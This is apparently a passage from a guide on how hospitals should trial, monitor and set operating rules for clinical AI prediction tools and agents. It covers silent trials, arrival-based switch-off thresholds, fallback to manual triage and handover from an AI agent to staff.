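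Extending the trial to a year raises the chance of including a mass-casualty incident to only about 11%. If 36 hospitals each ran a three-month trial, they could expect one incident in total, so even a large trial would provide little evidence about disasters. Hospitals would do better to time the trial for winter and use the simulator and drills to test how the tool handles disasters.

AI agents are harder to test silently. If the agent orders a CT scan that the real doctor doesn't, nobody does the scan, and the agent has to make its later decisions without the result. The agent's first few decisions for each patient are therefore better evidence than its later ones.

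The hospital also needs to decide who reads the predictions and when. If a researcher sees a warning about a patient whom staff have sent to the waiting room, keeping quiet would be hard to justify. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by looking at the results only after patients have left, or by agreeing in advance when to alert a doctor.

### Limited use and monitoring

Next, a few staff use the tool with real patients. The hospital learns how often they open its advice, how long they take to read it and whether they follow it. Testers can then replace their assumptions in the simulator with these figures.

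Hospitals will naturally start using the tool on weekdays, when senior doctors are available to catch mistakes. That protects patients, but staff may come to trust the tool based on its performance in the easiest conditions. The hospital should treat nights and weekends as separate steps and check the results of each before relying on the tool during those shifts.

Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the tool. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must collect data on how their tools perform after sale. Hospitals must monitor the tools and suspend any that they have reason to think pose a risk.

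Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff act on the predictions. Suppose 50 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and the tool flags 40 of them along with 60 others. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. If staff then prevent 10 of those 40 cases, only 40 patients deteriorate, 30 of them flagged. Measured recall falls to 75% and precision to 30%, although the tool is working as intended. Comparing these figures with those from the silent trial could lead the hospital to withdraw a useful tool, so the hospital should also record what staff did after each alert.

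Monitoring accuracy is too slow to protect patients in a sudden emergency. The hospital can't know whether a four-hour prediction was right until four hours have passed, and it would need data on hundreds of patients with long stays to detect a fall in recall like the one in Boston. It can measure arrivals, staff numbers and the amount of missing data almost immediately, so limits on the tool's use should depend on those measures.

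### From a tested range to an operating rule

An operating rule tells staff when they can rely on a tool. It starts from the range of conditions in which the tool passed its tests, which may be narrower than the range tested. For instance, the Boston simulations went up to 20% more arrivals, but at that level most of the patients the random forest did not flag still stayed over four hours.

A rule for that model might look like this, in a department that usually has 130 arrivals a day:

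| Arrivals in the past 24 hours | What the screen shows | What the bed planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 143 (10% above normal) | Predictions as usual | Uses them to plan beds |
| 144 to 156 (up to 20% above) | Predictions with a warning | Stops counting on beds from patients the model did not flag |
| More than 156 | No predictions | Asks the nurse in charge which patients will leave soon |

The 24-hour count works for a winter surge but reacts too slowly to a small, sudden incident. Eleven casualties, the median for explosions in Europe, would raise the count by only 8%. An hourly version of the same rule would be far too sensitive. The department averages 5.4 arrivals an hour, so a limit 20% above that would be 6.5. Even if the average never changed, seven or more patients would arrive by chance in about three of every ten hours.

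A better rule would have a separate, higher hourly limit. If the average were constant, 15 arrivals in an hour would happen by chance only four or five times a year. Real departments are busier in the afternoon than at night, so the limit should depend on the time of day. The tool should also hide its predictions as soon as the hospital declares a mass-casualty incident, even if the count has not yet risen. It should show them again only after conditions have stayed within the range for several hours, because repeated switching on and off would confuse staff.

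The rule also has to cover days when several conditions change at once. The Boston simulations changed one condition at a time, so a day with 10% more arrivals and 10% fewer clinicians falls outside the tested range. A strict rule would switch the model off on such days, which could happen often in winter, when the hospital most wants help with beds. The practical solution is to test these combinations before buying the tool.

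If a hospital switches off an AI tool for staff during an emergency, it can keep running the model in silent mode if its computers have the capacity, saving the predictions without showing them to anyone. The hospital would then have evidence of how the model performs in a real disaster, with no risk of staff receiving bad advice from it.

### Losing the tool when demand is highest

Switching off a tool in an emergency can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose nurses using a triage tool overlook 5 in 100 severely ill patients on an ordinary day. In a surge beyond the tested range, the figure is unknown and could be 6 or 20. If nurses working without the tool would overlook 8 in that surge, the hospital should switch it off only if it expects nurses using the tool to overlook more than 8.

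Rehearsing the fallback, which is sorting patients by hand, makes it safer to switch off a doubtful tool. Nurses who have relied on the tool for a year might overlook 12 patients without it, and the hospital would then be better off keeping the tool unless it expected the tool to miss more than 12.

A warning is less disruptive than switching the tool off, but staff in a crowded department may not read it. Switching off is probably better for tools that do tasks staff can quickly do themselves, such as sorting 20 people in a waiting room. It is worse for a tool that watches 400 inpatients for signs of deterioration, because no spare nurse could take over. The hospital might instead keep only that tool's highest-risk alerts. A triage tool could also hide its ranking but still show each patient's location and vital signs, which staff need either way.

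At 30 arrivals an hour, a 15-minute switch to paper would leave seven or eight new patients unsorted. If more casualties are on the way, the hospital should therefore switch before it reaches the limit. One person on every shift needs the authority to make that decision.

A hospital can rehearse working without the tool during an exercise it is already required to hold. Halfway through, the organiser announces that conditions are now outside the range in which the tool was tested. Assessors then time how long staff take to begin sorting patients by hand and count how many patients they lose track of. The exercise may also reveal practical problems at some hospitals, such as paper forms locked in an office.

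An AI agent needs a more careful handover, because it may have dozens of tasks in progress. Staff have to know which tests it has ordered, which results are pending and which beds it has reserved. The agent could save this list every few minutes somewhere staff can open without using the agent. In the exercise, a doctor should try to take over using only the list.
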